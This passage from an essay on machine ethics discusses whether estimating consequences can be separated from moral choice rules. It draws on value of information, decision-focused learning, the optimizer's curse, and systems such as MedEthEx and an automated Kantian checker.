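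### What a fact is worth

The *value of information* is the expected value of choosing after learning a fact, minus the expected value of choosing now. In the original table for Ann and Ben, A has an expected value of 2.0 and B has 1.8, so a machine that must choose now picks A. Suppose it could first learn whether A would really give Ann her three days of pleasure. If it would, A is worth 6 − 1 = 5 and the machine chooses it. If it would not, A is worth −1 and the machine switches to B, which is worth 1.8. Both answers are equally likely, so the expected value of asking first is

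0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 3.4.

The answer is therefore worth 3.4 − 2.0 = 1.4, and the machine should give up anything less than that to get it.

Learning whether B would help Ann would not improve the machine's choice, although the question seems just as natural. If B is certain to help her, its value is 2.0, which only ties with A, and if B is certain not to help, its value is 0. The machine can do no better than choose A in either case. Even if the machine already knew whether A would work, learning about B would not change its choice, because an A that works is better than B's best outcome (2.0) and an A that fails is worse than B's worst outcome (0).

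These figures depend on the choice rule as well as the probabilities. If Ben counts double, A falls to 1.0 and the machine initially chooses B. It would switch to A if it learned that B would not help Ann, so finding out whether B would help her, which was worthless before, is now worth 0.1. If a duty forbids A altogether, no fact about either act is worth anything.

| Choice rule | Value of learning whether A would help Ann | Value of learning whether B would help Ann |
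|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 1.4 | 0 |
| Ben counts double | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| A is forbidden | 0 | 0 |

The rule also determines how accurate an estimate needs to be. Suppose the machine can test whether A would help Ann, and the test is equally reliable whichever answer is true. A test that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.8, and one that is right 55% of the time only 0.05. A test that is right 53% of the time is worth nothing, because even a negative result leaves the probability that A would help Ann at 0.47, just above the tipping point of about 0.467. An estimator who does not know the tipping point cannot tell whether the better test is worth its cost.

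An estimator can sometimes rank sources of information without knowing anybody's values. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one source is at least as good as another for everyone who maximises expected utility, whatever their options and values, exactly when adding noise to the first could reproduce the second. By this standard, everybody should prefer the 80% test to the 55% test, if both are free. But no amount of noise will turn a test of A into a test of B, so which of those is better depends on the values at stake. Most decisions about what to investigate are like this. Attitudes to risk further complicate the comparison. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected gain in utility from the highest price one should pay for the information, and advises against using the expected gain to compare information across decisions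 when risk attitude is important.

### Which facts are relevant

Calculating the value of information requires a list of facts the machine might gather. No person would include the colour of Ann's front door, but a program needs some way to exclude it.

This is a version of the *frame problem*. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrow form of it in 1969. A program that represents the effects of acts in logic has to infer everything an act leaves unchanged, for example that a block keeps its colour when it is moved. Programmers now have good ways to do this. Philosophers use the same name for the wider problem of how a machine can tell which facts are relevant to its choice without first examining all of them.

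Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that carries the battery, without realising that this brings the bomb out too. Its designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its acts. This robot has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. They build a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it is still identifying thousands of consequences to ignore when its bomb goes off.

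The value of information does not solve this problem, because calculating it also takes time. With 30 yes-or-no facts, a machine could consider learning more than a billion different sets of facts. It can't assess the facts one at a time, because two facts can be worthless separately but valuable together.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argue in *What Does the Frame Problem Tell us About Moral Normativity?* (2009) that the frame problem supports the view that no exceptionless principles fully capture morality. Cognitive scientists often treat thinking as computation, in which the mind manipulates representations according to programmable rules. This approach has long failed to solve the frame problem, yet people usually notice what matters in a situation quickly. Horgan and Timmons take this to suggest that human judgements of relevance do not consist in following such rules. If so, people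 could also master morality without rules, and their competence would be no reason to think that exceptionless principles capture it.

The argument is more convincing about what moral competence requires than about morality itself. Act utilitarianism is an exceptionless principle, and it could be true even if nobody could list in advance all the facts that affect people's pleasure. Machine learning has also weakened the inference from the failure of explicit rules, because a trained neural network, though still a program, can learn to respond to relevant features without anyone writing rules of relevance for it.

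The frame problem makes it hard to estimate consequences without knowing what choice the estimates are for. An estimator without this information has no basis for leaving anything out except guesses about what people usually want to know. With unlimited time it would not need to leave anything out, so the difficulty comes from limited resources and counts against separability in practice.

### Acting in order to learn

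There is an exact mathematical account of how a machine should choose when it can observe its environment only partly. The machine keeps a *belief state*, which gives a probability b(s) for each state s that the environment might be in. After doing act a and observing o, it calculates a new probability for each state s′:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum predicts where the act is likely to lead. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. The machine then rescales the results so they add to 1.

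This formula contains no term for good or bad, so the machine can update its beliefs without knowing its goal. The control engineer Karl Åström showed in 1965 that the current belief state contains everything from the machine's history that it needs to choose well, for any goal that depends only on the states and acts represented in the model. An egoist's machine and a utilitarian's machine that start with the same beliefs and have the same history should therefore agree about the facts, which strongly supports informational separability.

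However, the goal affects what history the machine has. Suppose Ann can take a test that shows for certain whether A would help her, at a cost of 0.5 in discomfort. Let b be the probability that A would help her. The options have these expected values:

- Do A now: 6b − 1
- Do B now: 1.8
- Test, then do the better act: 5b + 1.8(1 − b) − 0.5 = 1.3 + 3.2b

Testing is best when b is between about 0.16 and 0.82. When b is 0.5, testing has an expected value of 2.9, compared with 2.0 for doing A now. A machine that counted only immediate effects would never choose the test, because the test itself helps nobody and is slightly unpleasant. If Ben counts double, testing is best when b is between about 0.23 and 0.87.

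Now consider a machine that gives weight only to Ben. It has no reason to test Ann, because B is better for Ben whatever the result, so its probability that A would help her stays at 0.5. Both machines update correctly, but only the one that gives Ann some weight learns anything about her. (The problems with certainty equivalence described earlier avoid this complication, because the planner's acts do not change the uncertainty.)

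Exact belief states also take a lot of computation. An environment with 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible states, and the hardness results for Bayesian networks suggest that no method will make updating fast in every case. Real machines have to approximate, and the goal determines which approximations are safe. If A is forbidden, a program can safely merge the states where A would help Ann with those where it would not, but if A is allowed, merging them makes the test useless.

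### Training a predictor on accuracy or on regret

When a predictor can't be right about everything, its designers can choose where it makes its mistakes. *Decision-focused learning* trains a predictor to produce good choices instead of accurate predictions. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) compare it with ordinary training, which they call prediction-focused, in their survey *Decision-Focused Learning*. Both methods go through past cases in which the true values are known and adjust the predictor a little after each one.

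| Step | Training on accuracy | Training on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predict the unknown values | Predict the unknown values |
| 2 | – | Find the act that the predictions make look best |
| 3 | Measure the squared error of the predictions | Measure the regret of that act, using the true values |
| 4 | Adjust the predictor to reduce the error | Adjust the predictor to reduce the regret |

The results can differ a great deal. Suppose act A is truly worth 10 and act B is worth 9.

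| Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Total squared error | Act chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | 9.6 | 0.72 | B | 1 |
| 15 | 4 | 50 | A | 0 |

The second pair of predictions has about 70 times the squared error of the first but leads to the right choice. Overestimating the value of the best act and underestimating the values of the others does not change the choice, so training a predictor on regret does not penalize these errors.

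Training on regret is hard because the usual training methods measure how a small adjustment changes the result, and a small adjustment to a prediction usually leaves the regret unchanged. If the predictor raises its figure for A from 9.4 to 9.5, for example, the machine still chooses B and the regret is still 1. Researchers therefore train on smoother substitutes for regret. The machine also has to solve the decision problem again for every training case. On a scheduling problem, Mandi and colleagues found that training with four of the methods took almost 100 times as long as training a predictor on accuracy.

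Mandi and colleagues tested eleven methods on seven problems and found that training on regret did not always work best. One problem was to find the cheapest route across a grid of 25 points. To see what happens when predictions cannot be perfect, they deliberately used a predictor that could learn only linear relationships between the available data and the costs. When the true relationship was linear, training on accuracy produced the lowest regret. One regret method, SPO, came close, and the others did considerably worse. When the true relationship was strongly curved, nearly all the regret methods did better than training on accuracy.

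The regret methods had a clearer advantage on maps from the computer game Warcraft II, where a neural network estimated the cost of crossing each square from a picture. Every regret method tested on these maps beat training on accuracy. Training on accuracy did worse as the maps grew from 12 × 12 to 30 × 30 squares. With more squares, an error of the same size is more likely to change the route somewhere. But on a portfolio problem, training on accuracy did very well, and four of the regret methods did worse. The survey also describes a study of delivery routes that found no advantage in training on regret. The researchers attributed this to having fewer than 200 training cases.

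The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives a general explanation for this pattern. Suppose a driver can take a route with a fixed cost of 1, or another route whose cost depends on a condition x, such as the weather. The driver should change routes when x is about 1, but if the second route's cost is predicted with the straight line that fits the data best, the change comes at x = 4. A line that fits worse overall can reach a cost of 1 at the right value of x and give nearly perfect decisions. Any straight line will be wrong somewhere, and training on regret, the extra cost of choosing the wrong route, puts the errors where they don't change the choice. When collecting more data, it is better to record journeys with x close to 1. Journeys with x above 4 improve the overall fit, but the right route for them is already clear.

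If the true relationship is among those the predictor can learn, however, training on accuracy usually needs less data, according to Liu. For problems like this one, where the cost of a plan is a sum of unknown quantities, an accurate estimate of each quantity's mean is enough to make the best decision. The full error also shows how far off each prediction was and in which direction, while a regret of zero shows only that the choice was right.

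Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, say that accuracy and decision quality are "not inherently at odds". They prove that, under certain conditions, the adjustment that reduces regret fastest is the ordinary prediction error, with the part that doesn't affect the decision removed and the rest rescaled. The conditions include a smoothly curved objective and limits on the decision that still bind when the predictions change slightly.

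For example, suppose a machine divides a fixed number of nursing hours between Ann and Ben, and the benefit of each further hour falls equally fast for both. The machine overestimates the benefit of an hour by 3 for Ann and by 1 for Ben. The average error of 2 has no effect, because raising both predictions by the same amount leaves the division unchanged. The remaining errors, +1 for Ann and −1 for Ben, cause the machine to give Ann too many hours, so training needs to correct only these. In tests on artificial linear problems and one real-world problem, Lee and colleagues report that their method based on this result had lower regret and trained faster than the alternatives in most settings.

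A predictor trained on regret may give figures that are useless for any other purpose. Suppose that act C becomes available, worth 12, and both predictors estimate its value correctly. The predictor that gave A and B values of 9.4 and 9.6 now leads the machine to choose C correctly, but the one that gave them 15 and 4 still leads it to choose A, with a regret of 2. Lee and colleagues found that their method kept its advantage when they changed the limits on the decision, so the damage need not be severe, but Mandi and colleagues list transfer between related decisions as an open problem. A designer who expects the choice rule to change has good reason to train the predictor for accuracy, even if this makes today's choices somewhat worse.

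These results are the best experimental evidence so far against practical separability, because they show, in more than isolated cases, that a predictor can score better on its own test and still lead to worse choices. But perfect predictions always give zero regret, so the advantage of training on regret depends on limits in the predictor or its data. The results therefore do not show that an accurate estimator needs to know the choice rule.

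### Why the chosen act tends to disappoint

Choosing also affects how much one should trust an estimate. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) showed that if a decision-maker picks the act with the highest estimate, that act turns out worse than estimated on average, even if the errors in every estimate average zero.

Suppose two acts are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one estimate will be +1 in three cases out of four, so the higher estimate averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Neither estimate is biased, but picking the higher one favours acts whose value is overestimated. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this upward bias from Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the average of the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest average estimate. The paper relates the bias to overfitting,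 in which a model matches chance features of its training data.

If a machine chooses the act with the highest estimate from three equally good acts, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, it overestimates the chosen act by 0.85 on average. With 30 such acts the figure is about 2, and with a million it is nearly 5. The Andersons saw a machine's ability to consider more possible acts than a person would as an advantage, but if its estimates are noisy, considering more acts also makes it overestimate the one it picks by more.

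The effect shrinks when the acts really differ. The table assumes three acts with equally spaced true values and the same errors as before.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Probability of choosing the best act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original paper, which had a simulation error and gave a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1.

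When all three acts are equally good, the machine will expect too much of the one it picks, but it can't choose badly. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes this distinction between disappointment and regret for randomised experiments, and points out that minimising regret requires only picking the best option, not knowing how good it is. Overestimating the winner does lead to bad choices in two common situations. One is when the machine compares it with something whose value is already known, such as doing nothing. The other is when some estimates are much noisier than others, because the noisiest are then the most likely to be the highest.

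Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning a probability distribution for how good such acts tend to be. If true values are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate y has errors with standard deviation s, the corrected estimate is

m + b(y − m), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²).

This is called *shrinkage*, because it pulls every estimate towards the mean, and pulls noisy estimates further. Suppose that m = 0 and τ = 1. The estimated value of act X is 3 in a careful study, with s = 0.5, and that of act Y is 4 in a rough one, with s = 2. For X, b is 0.8 and the corrected estimate is 2.4. For Y, b is 0.2 and the corrected estimate is 0.8, so X is the better choice. If the two studies had been equally noisy, shrinkage would have lowered both estimates without changing their order.

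The correction works because it gives an act's average true value given the estimates, which the machine has when it chooses. An ordinary unbiased estimate is instead right on average for a given true value, which the machine does not know. Since the estimates alone determine which act wins, learning that an act won adds no information that would change its corrected figure.

The correction can be large in practice. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving the instructions given to language models, estimates an average gain of 1.02% from the changes it tried, with a standard deviation of 1.88% across those changes. The typical standard error was 3.05%, which gives a b of about 0.28. A change with that standard error and a measured gain of 5% would have a corrected gain of about 2.1%.

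But the prior has to be roughly right. The 2026 version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* reports simulations of 10,000 experiments in which shrinkage removed the bias at every selection threshold when the prior matched the true distribution of effects. In the earlier version, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warned that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the choice of prior, perhaps especially after selection. If τ is really 1 but the analyst assumes 2, an estimate of 2 with s = 1 shrinks only to 1.6 instead of 1.0. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post about the original paper, objected on these grounds that the remedy might only hide old mistakes.

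Choosing a good prior is still a factual problem. An estimator can apply the same reasoning to the probabilities of the outcomes before anyone attaches values to them, and the resulting expected values will be free of the curse whichever values the chooser uses. Avoiding the curse therefore requires estimating differently, but the estimator doesn't need to know the choice rule. The curse causes trouble in practice when a team tests its estimates only for bias and passes them on without their margins of error, because the chooser then cannot correct them.

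### What unlimited data and computing power would not change

An estimator with unlimited records and computing power could predict each act's effects as well as the evidence allows, so regret training would offer it no advantage, and it would have time to consider every fact. But if the records could not show whether A would help Ann in particular, somebody would still have to make a value judgement about whether finding out was worth her discomfort. A machine that has to use resources or burden people to get information must apply its principle before the information is complete. Informational separability therefore fails for gathering evidence, though not for interpreting it.

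As with the injections, the estimator could do without the rule by evaluating complete plans. In Ann's case there are only six: do A, do B, or test her and respond to the two possible results in one of four ways. But with ten yes-or-no tests and two acts, there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways of responding to the results.

It is much simpler for the chooser to send the estimator only the value of each answer. If the estimator has a value of 1.4 for one answer about Ann and zero for the other, it can direct its work sensibly without any information about how much each person counts. It will need new values whenever the rule or the available acts change.

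## What other moral theories need to know

The Andersons said that estimating consequences and computing the right action are separate tasks for act utilitarianism, a theory they soon stopped using as the basis for their programs. Designers who prefer another theory may be able to keep a utilitarian's estimates and replace only the rule for choosing an action. If they can't, someone will have to supply facts that no forecast of people's pleasure contains.

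### Rules that can share a utilitarian's data

In the original table, act A gives Ann an expected 3.0 and Ben −1.0, and act B gives them 1.8 and 0. A rule that favours the worst-off person compares the lowest figure under each act, so it favours B (0) over A (−1.0), whereas maximising the total favours A. Both rules use the same estimates, and so could an egoist or anyone who gives extra weight to people who do badly. A laboratory could therefore build one estimator for all these rules without asking which of them its customers accept.

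The worst-off rule even removes the hard question of how strongly Ben feels things compared with Ann. If he feels them k times as strongly, the option with the higher total switches from A to B once k passes 1.2. The worst-off rule compares −k with 0, so it picks B for every positive k.

In other ways the rule needs more information. The table records only the changes that each act makes. A utilitarian can ignore how well off Ann and Ben were already, because that adds the same amount to both totals. Suppose that Ann's life over the same period is otherwise worth −10 and Ben's +10. Act A then leaves Ann at −7 and act B leaves her at −8.2, while Ben ends up at 9 or 10. Ann is the worst off either way, so the rule now picks A. An estimator built only to calculate the total might not have recorded the −10.

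"Worst off" is also ambiguous under uncertainty. In the earlier coin example, Ann and Ben each have an even chance of +10 under both C and D. But under C they win or lose together, so the person who ends up worst off has an even chance of getting 10. Under D that person always gets nothing. Applying a rule about how people actually end up therefore requires the joint probabilities.

*Ethics for Robots* (Leben, 2019) compares algorithms based on the philosopher John Rawls's theory, which gives priority to the worst off, with utilitarian and libertarian ones. One test case is a self-driving car that will harm somebody whatever it does. A Rawlsian or utilitarian car could work from each person's chances of injury. A car that follows a libertarian theory of natural rights would also need information about who has a right to what. People usually acquire rights through past agreements and transfers,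 which a prediction of injuries doesn't include.

### Scoring several duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that several duties bind us at once. Each is a *prima facie* duty, which we should fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides it. Anderson and colleagues list Ross's seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, justice, doing good, avoiding harm, and improving oneself. The first four depend largely on the past. Applying them requires knowing what somebody promised, whom they wronged, who helped them and how people have behaved. Records and witnesses can often establish these facts as reliably as a forecaster can predict future ones, so the estimation task could include them fairly easily.

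Ross did not say how to choose when duties conflict, beyond using intuition. The Andersons' program W.D., named after Ross, was an early attempt to compute that choice. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, its user has to describe the situation by rating numerically how far each possible act satisfies or violates each duty.

MedEthEx, a later program, applies the same idea to one kind of medical dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the healthcare worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to avoid harm (nonmaleficence), do good (beneficence) and respect the patient's autonomy. Each option gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy if the worker believes the refusal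 is fully autonomous and +1 if not.

The treatment might prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm, and it might bring no benefit, some benefit or significant benefit. With two possible levels of autonomy, that makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases. The team gave the program the right answer for four of them. The scores below are in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

| Patient's refusal | Try again | Accept | Right act |
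|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic for long-held religious reasons | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| Refuses relief from a virus's symptoms because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Refuses life-extending chemotherapy, convinced that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Refuses simple surgery for a facial growth, probably from depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

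For each case, the program subtracts the wrong act's scores from the right act's. The chemotherapy case gives (2, 2, −2), a positive example of one act being preferable to another. Swapping the acts gives (−2, −2, 2), a negative example. The program uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. It starts with the hypothesis that every act is preferable to every other, then adds and refines conditions until the hypothesis covers no negative example.

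The result was a set of four conditions, any one of which makes an act preferable. One requires the act to be ahead by at least 1 on avoiding harm and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy. Under the four conditions together, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or forgo a significant benefit. The worker should therefore accept the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases and try again in the other seven.

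The team reported that this principle correctly covered the 14 cases it had not trained on. The judgements came from two bioethicists' published work and the team's own ethicist, whose views Anderson and colleagues say reflect a general consensus. This is modest evidence that the method would work elsewhere, because the cases were few and the pattern was simple. But the result does answer a question about the choice rule, because no weighted sum with fixed weights for the three duties could give the same verdicts. The worker should try again if a refusal is not fully autonomous and would cause some preventable harm but no loss of benefit. A weighted sum gives that verdict only if harm has a greater weight than autonomy. The worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal even if it would cause severe harm, which requires harm to have less than three quarters of autonomy's weight.

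In MedEthEx, a person supplies the scores and the program applies the principle, a division of work the Andersons said was possible. But the person may already have made a moral judgement by choosing the scores.

The second case in the table suggests so. Anderson and colleagues scored relief from the symptoms as a benefit and gave the treatment 0 for preventing harm. Someone else might count untreated symptoms as a mild harm and score it +1, in which case, under the learned principle, the worker should try again. Both people could agree about the virus, the drug and how the patient will feel, but disagree about the line between harming and failing to benefit. The system has that line because Ross thought the duty not to harm was stronger than the duty to benefit.

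The first case depends on the autonomy score in the same way. A fully autonomous decision must rest on sufficient understanding and be sufficiently free of pressures such as pain or irrational fear. A doctor who treated the patient's religious belief like the false rumours would score the refusal +1 instead of +2, and the principle would then require trying again in this case too. "Sufficiently" and "irrational" are partly evaluative, and an expert who already thinks the doctor should respect the refusal may be more willing to call it autonomous.

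Not every user has to make these judgements. MedEthEx has an interface that asks questions and uses knowledge from ethicists to convert the answers into scores. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* describes a related system, EthEl, which reminds patients to take their medication. Its inputs are closer to plain description. An overseer enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to occur, and EthEl raises the scores as time passes. A doctor can supply these figures without thinking about Ross's theory, because the designers have already made the judgement in the conversion formula.

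The Andersons also treated the scoring scheme as dependent on ethics. They thought the number of levels should ideally depend on how many are needed to distinguish cases that differ ethically, and that new duties might have to be added for the same reason. The paper on their later system, *GENETH*, counts finding the ethically relevant features, along with weighing the duties, as part of the difficulty of developing principles. The method outlined on their project website, *Machine Ethics*, starts by determining the relevant features and duties from cases on which there is a consensus, and only then derives a principle. Moral verdicts therefore determine the form that the data must take. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit also use judged cases, to learn how moral reasons of different strengths combine, but somebody must first describe each case in terms of the reasons it contains.

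### Testing a principle of action

Immanuel Kant's ethics seems to avoid most of the need to estimate consequences. One version of his moral rule, the Formula of Universal Law, permits people to act only on principles that everyone could act on. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) expressed this rule in about 100 lines of logic for Isabelle, a program that finds and checks proofs.

The input is a *maxim*, the principle on which someone understands themselves to be acting. Singh represents it as three items:

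(circumstances, act, goal).

An example of a maxim is "when I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". A maxim is effective for an agent if its goal comes about exactly when the agent acts on it. Singh's system supposes that everyone acts on the maxim, and prohibits it if it is then no longer effective. If everyone made false promises to repay, lenders would stop lending, so the system prohibits this maxim.

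The system can also distinguish lies from jokes. In both, the speaker knowingly says something false, but only a liar's goal requires somebody to believe it. Singh adds the assumption that if everyone said false things about a certain matter, nobody would believe them. Isabelle then proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. A joke and a lie could use the same words and have the same effects on the listener, so applying the rule requires knowing the speaker's purpose as well as the consequences.

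Singh argues that Kantian ethics is easier to automate partly because it needs far less knowledge of the world than consequentialism does. A Kantian system represents an act the same way whether it affects one person or a million. Singh is right that this considerably reduces the information the machine needs. The machine does not have to count the people affected or measure how strongly they feel, and it can ignore the remote effects that trouble Greaves.

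Kant's test saves less work when the effects of universal adoption are not obvious. Suppose a self-driving car has the maxim "when the main road is jammed, I will use the side street, to get home sooner". If every car in the jam did this, whether they would still get home sooner would depend on the number of cars and the width of the side street. Predicting the result requires a traffic model, and past records may not help, because the whole jam has never turned off at once. The lying example avoids this difficulty because nearly everyone agrees that trust would collapse. So Kant's test replaces a forecast of what this act will do with a forecast of what would happen if everyone did it, which is sometimes easier and sometimes harder to make.

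Many Kantians would reply that the maxim about the side street leaves out something important, such as the driver's willingness to let others go first. The verdict then depends on how somebody describes the act. Singh discusses the maxim of lying for easy money if one is called John Doe. Hardly anybody has that name, so everyone could adopt the maxim without undermining trust, and it passes the test. The obvious response is that the name is not morally relevant, but the logic provides no way to determine this. Critics of Kant say that a man's maxim of marrying a man fails because human reproduction would stop if all men followed it. Kantians answer that the proper circumstance is "when I love a man", not "when I am a man", and that the maxim passes when described this way. Choosing between these circumstances requires understanding what marriage is for.

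A murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim raises the same issue. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who argues that one may lie to him because he is hiding his intentions and is therefore a liar himself. If he announces his intentions honestly, the victim is in just as much danger, but Korsgaard's argument no longer applies, and she says that one should refuse to answer.

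Singh calls the choice of relevant circumstances a limitation of the system and leaves it to a future "input parser", which would turn real situations into maxims. A military drone, for example, would have to decide whether "next to a hospital" belongs in its maxim about bombing a factory. The parser would therefore have to make judgements, as well as describe the situation, before the Kantian rule is applied. Singh's system passed all eight tests of coherence with the philosophical literature, while an earlier formalisation passed two and the basic logic alone passed none. These tests examine the logic and provide no evidence about how well anyone could build the parser.

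### Means, side effects and intentions

Suppose a trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, a machine can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the machine can stop the trolley by pushing a large person in front of it, which will kill that person. Either act leaves one person dead and five alive, so a list of outcomes does not distinguish them. Many people would accept the first act and reject the second, and the doctrine of double effect is meant to explain why. Under this doctrine, causing harm as a side effect of doing good can be permissible even where causing the same harm as a means is not.

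Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, give these conditions for a permissible act:

1. The act is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net good exceeds some positive amount γ.
3. The agent intends only the good effects.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in the situation.

The first needs somebody to rank acts in advance as forbidden, neutral or obligatory, which is a moral judgement. The fifth requires a kind of reasoning that they leave for future work.

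The second condition uses ordinary utilitarian data. At each moment up to a chosen horizon H, the machine adds the value of the states that the act has started and subtracts the value of the states that it has ended:

Σₜ (value of states started − value of states ended) > γ.

The formula has no term for probability, so a real machine would need a version with one.

To check the fourth condition, the machine deletes all stored information that mentions the people or objects involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect would still follow. The diverted trolley would still miss the five if nobody were on the side track, so that person's death is a side effect. Without the large person, the trolley would hit the five, so that death is a means. The machine can run this test on a causal model, which a good estimator might have anyway, but not on a list of outcomes.

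The test is too crude for many ordinary cases. Suppose an injection gives Ann a sore arm today and protects her from a disease next month. If the machine deletes everything that mentions Ann, the protection disappears along with the soreness, so the sore arm counts as a means to the protection. Nearly any treatment with an early side effect would fail for the same reason. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is "far from perfect", and in particular that it becomes unintuitive when the harm and the benefit involve the same objects. A better test would need to represent the mechanism in more detail, including whether the soreness itself produces the protection.

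Intention is a different kind of information, because even a perfect causal model of an act's effects would not reveal it. One agent might divert the trolley to save the five, and another because he hates the person on the side track, yet the act and all its effects could be identical. We have to infer people's intentions from what they say and how else they behave, but a planning program may keep a record, readable by its designers, of which predicted effects it was searching for.

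Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest using their conditions as a separate layer that checks the acts of another system, which they say could be a planner, a neural network or almost anything else that exposes a few parameters. If that worked, it would be good evidence for practical separability. But a neural network does not normally expose its intentions, and inferring them is a hard research problem. The order of work also changes, because the layer's check depends on why the system favours an act. The machine therefore has to do some choosing before it can complete the data for the rule.

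How much of this a program needs depends on the version of the doctrine. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* describes one by Berreby and colleagues that forbids an act if it is intrinsically bad, if one of its bad effects leads to a good effect, or if its effects are bad overall. Those rules don't depend on intentions, so a causal model and a list of intrinsically bad acts are enough. By contrast, the version in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) refers to what the agent believes when it acts, and it permits harm as a means if the agent knows that the harm will fall only on itself. A soldier may throw himself on a grenade to save others but may not throw somebody else on it. A machine using this version must therefore represent beliefs about itself as well as effects on the people present.

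### Seeing what matters

Virtue ethics makes the agent's character central. Whether a gift is generous depends on why the giver gives it and perhaps on how the giver usually behaves, so the machine may need years of history to assess one act. Singh thinks character is hard to represent to a computer. So far, this only means that the machine needs more data. Several philosophers sympathetic to virtue ethics have a deeper objection to the Andersons' picture. They think that acting morally is mostly a matter of seeing the situation properly, and that little may remain to be computed afterwards.

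In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Iris Murdoch describes a mother-in-law who thinks her son's wife is common and childish. Suspecting that she is being snobbish and jealous, she makes an effort to look again, and gradually comes to see the younger woman as refreshingly simple and youthful. Her outward behaviour was perfect all along, so it does not change. Murdoch considers the change in how she sees her daughter-in-law a moral achievement in itself.

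Lawrence Blum's *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1991) gives a more practical example. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train near a standing woman with heavy shopping bags. John is aware of her, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. If they each used a utilitarian program such as Jeremy to decide whether to stand up, Joan would enter the woman's discomfort and John would not. The program would calculate correctly for both of them but could still give John the wrong answer.

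This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the data are the easy part, but the Andersons did not think so. Discomfort is also a psychological fact, and a machine could look for signs of it in every passenger without any moral concepts. The objection is more serious for *thick* concepts such as cruelty, humiliation and betrayal, which both describe and evaluate. If a choice rule forbids cruelty, the estimator has to identify which acts would be cruel.

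A natural reply is that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ descriptively. If one remark is cruel and another is not, there must be a difference in the words, the tone, the speaker's motive, the listener's history or something else that could be described neutrally. So an estimator that reported enough neutral facts would always include whatever made the cruel remark cruel, and the choice rule could determine the right action from those facts.

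John McDowell objected, in papers from around 1980, that the neutral facts may have no pattern an outsider could recognise. A blow, a silence and an overgenerous present can all be cruel. Each can be described neutrally, but someone without the concept of cruelty might not see why they belong together or whether another act belongs with them. The earlier reply shows that a complete description contains the relevant facts, but not which of them the estimator should select, and no real estimator can report everything.

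Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith answered in 2000 that there must be some pattern, because people learn words like "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. That seems right, and machine learning makes it easier to accept that a program might be able to learn a pattern nobody can state. But the program would learn this one from examples that people had already sorted into cruel and not cruel. Even if the finished detector took only sound and video as input, moral judgement would have entered through the labels, much as a judgement entered the hospital algorithm through the choice of cost as its target. A team without the concept of cruelty would need help from people who had it to build the detector.

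Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of *particularism*, raises a further difficulty about how a machine should use the features it has found. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he argues that a feature which favours an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against it. If you lend me a book, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but it may be no reason at all if I find out that you stole it from a library. MedEthEx is built on the opposite assumption about its duties. Each of its conditions sets a minimum, so satisfying a duty more fully can never make an act worse. Jeremy similarly counts a torturer's enjoyment as a small point in favour of torture, while many people think that it makes the torture worse.

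A fuller description of the feature, such as "borrowing a book from its rightful owner", often restores the pattern, but Dancy's followers expect that there will always be further exceptions. In a narrow domain like refusals of treatment, exceptions may be rare enough for a program to do well while ignoring them, so particularism is a bigger problem for general-purpose moral machines than for specialised advisers.

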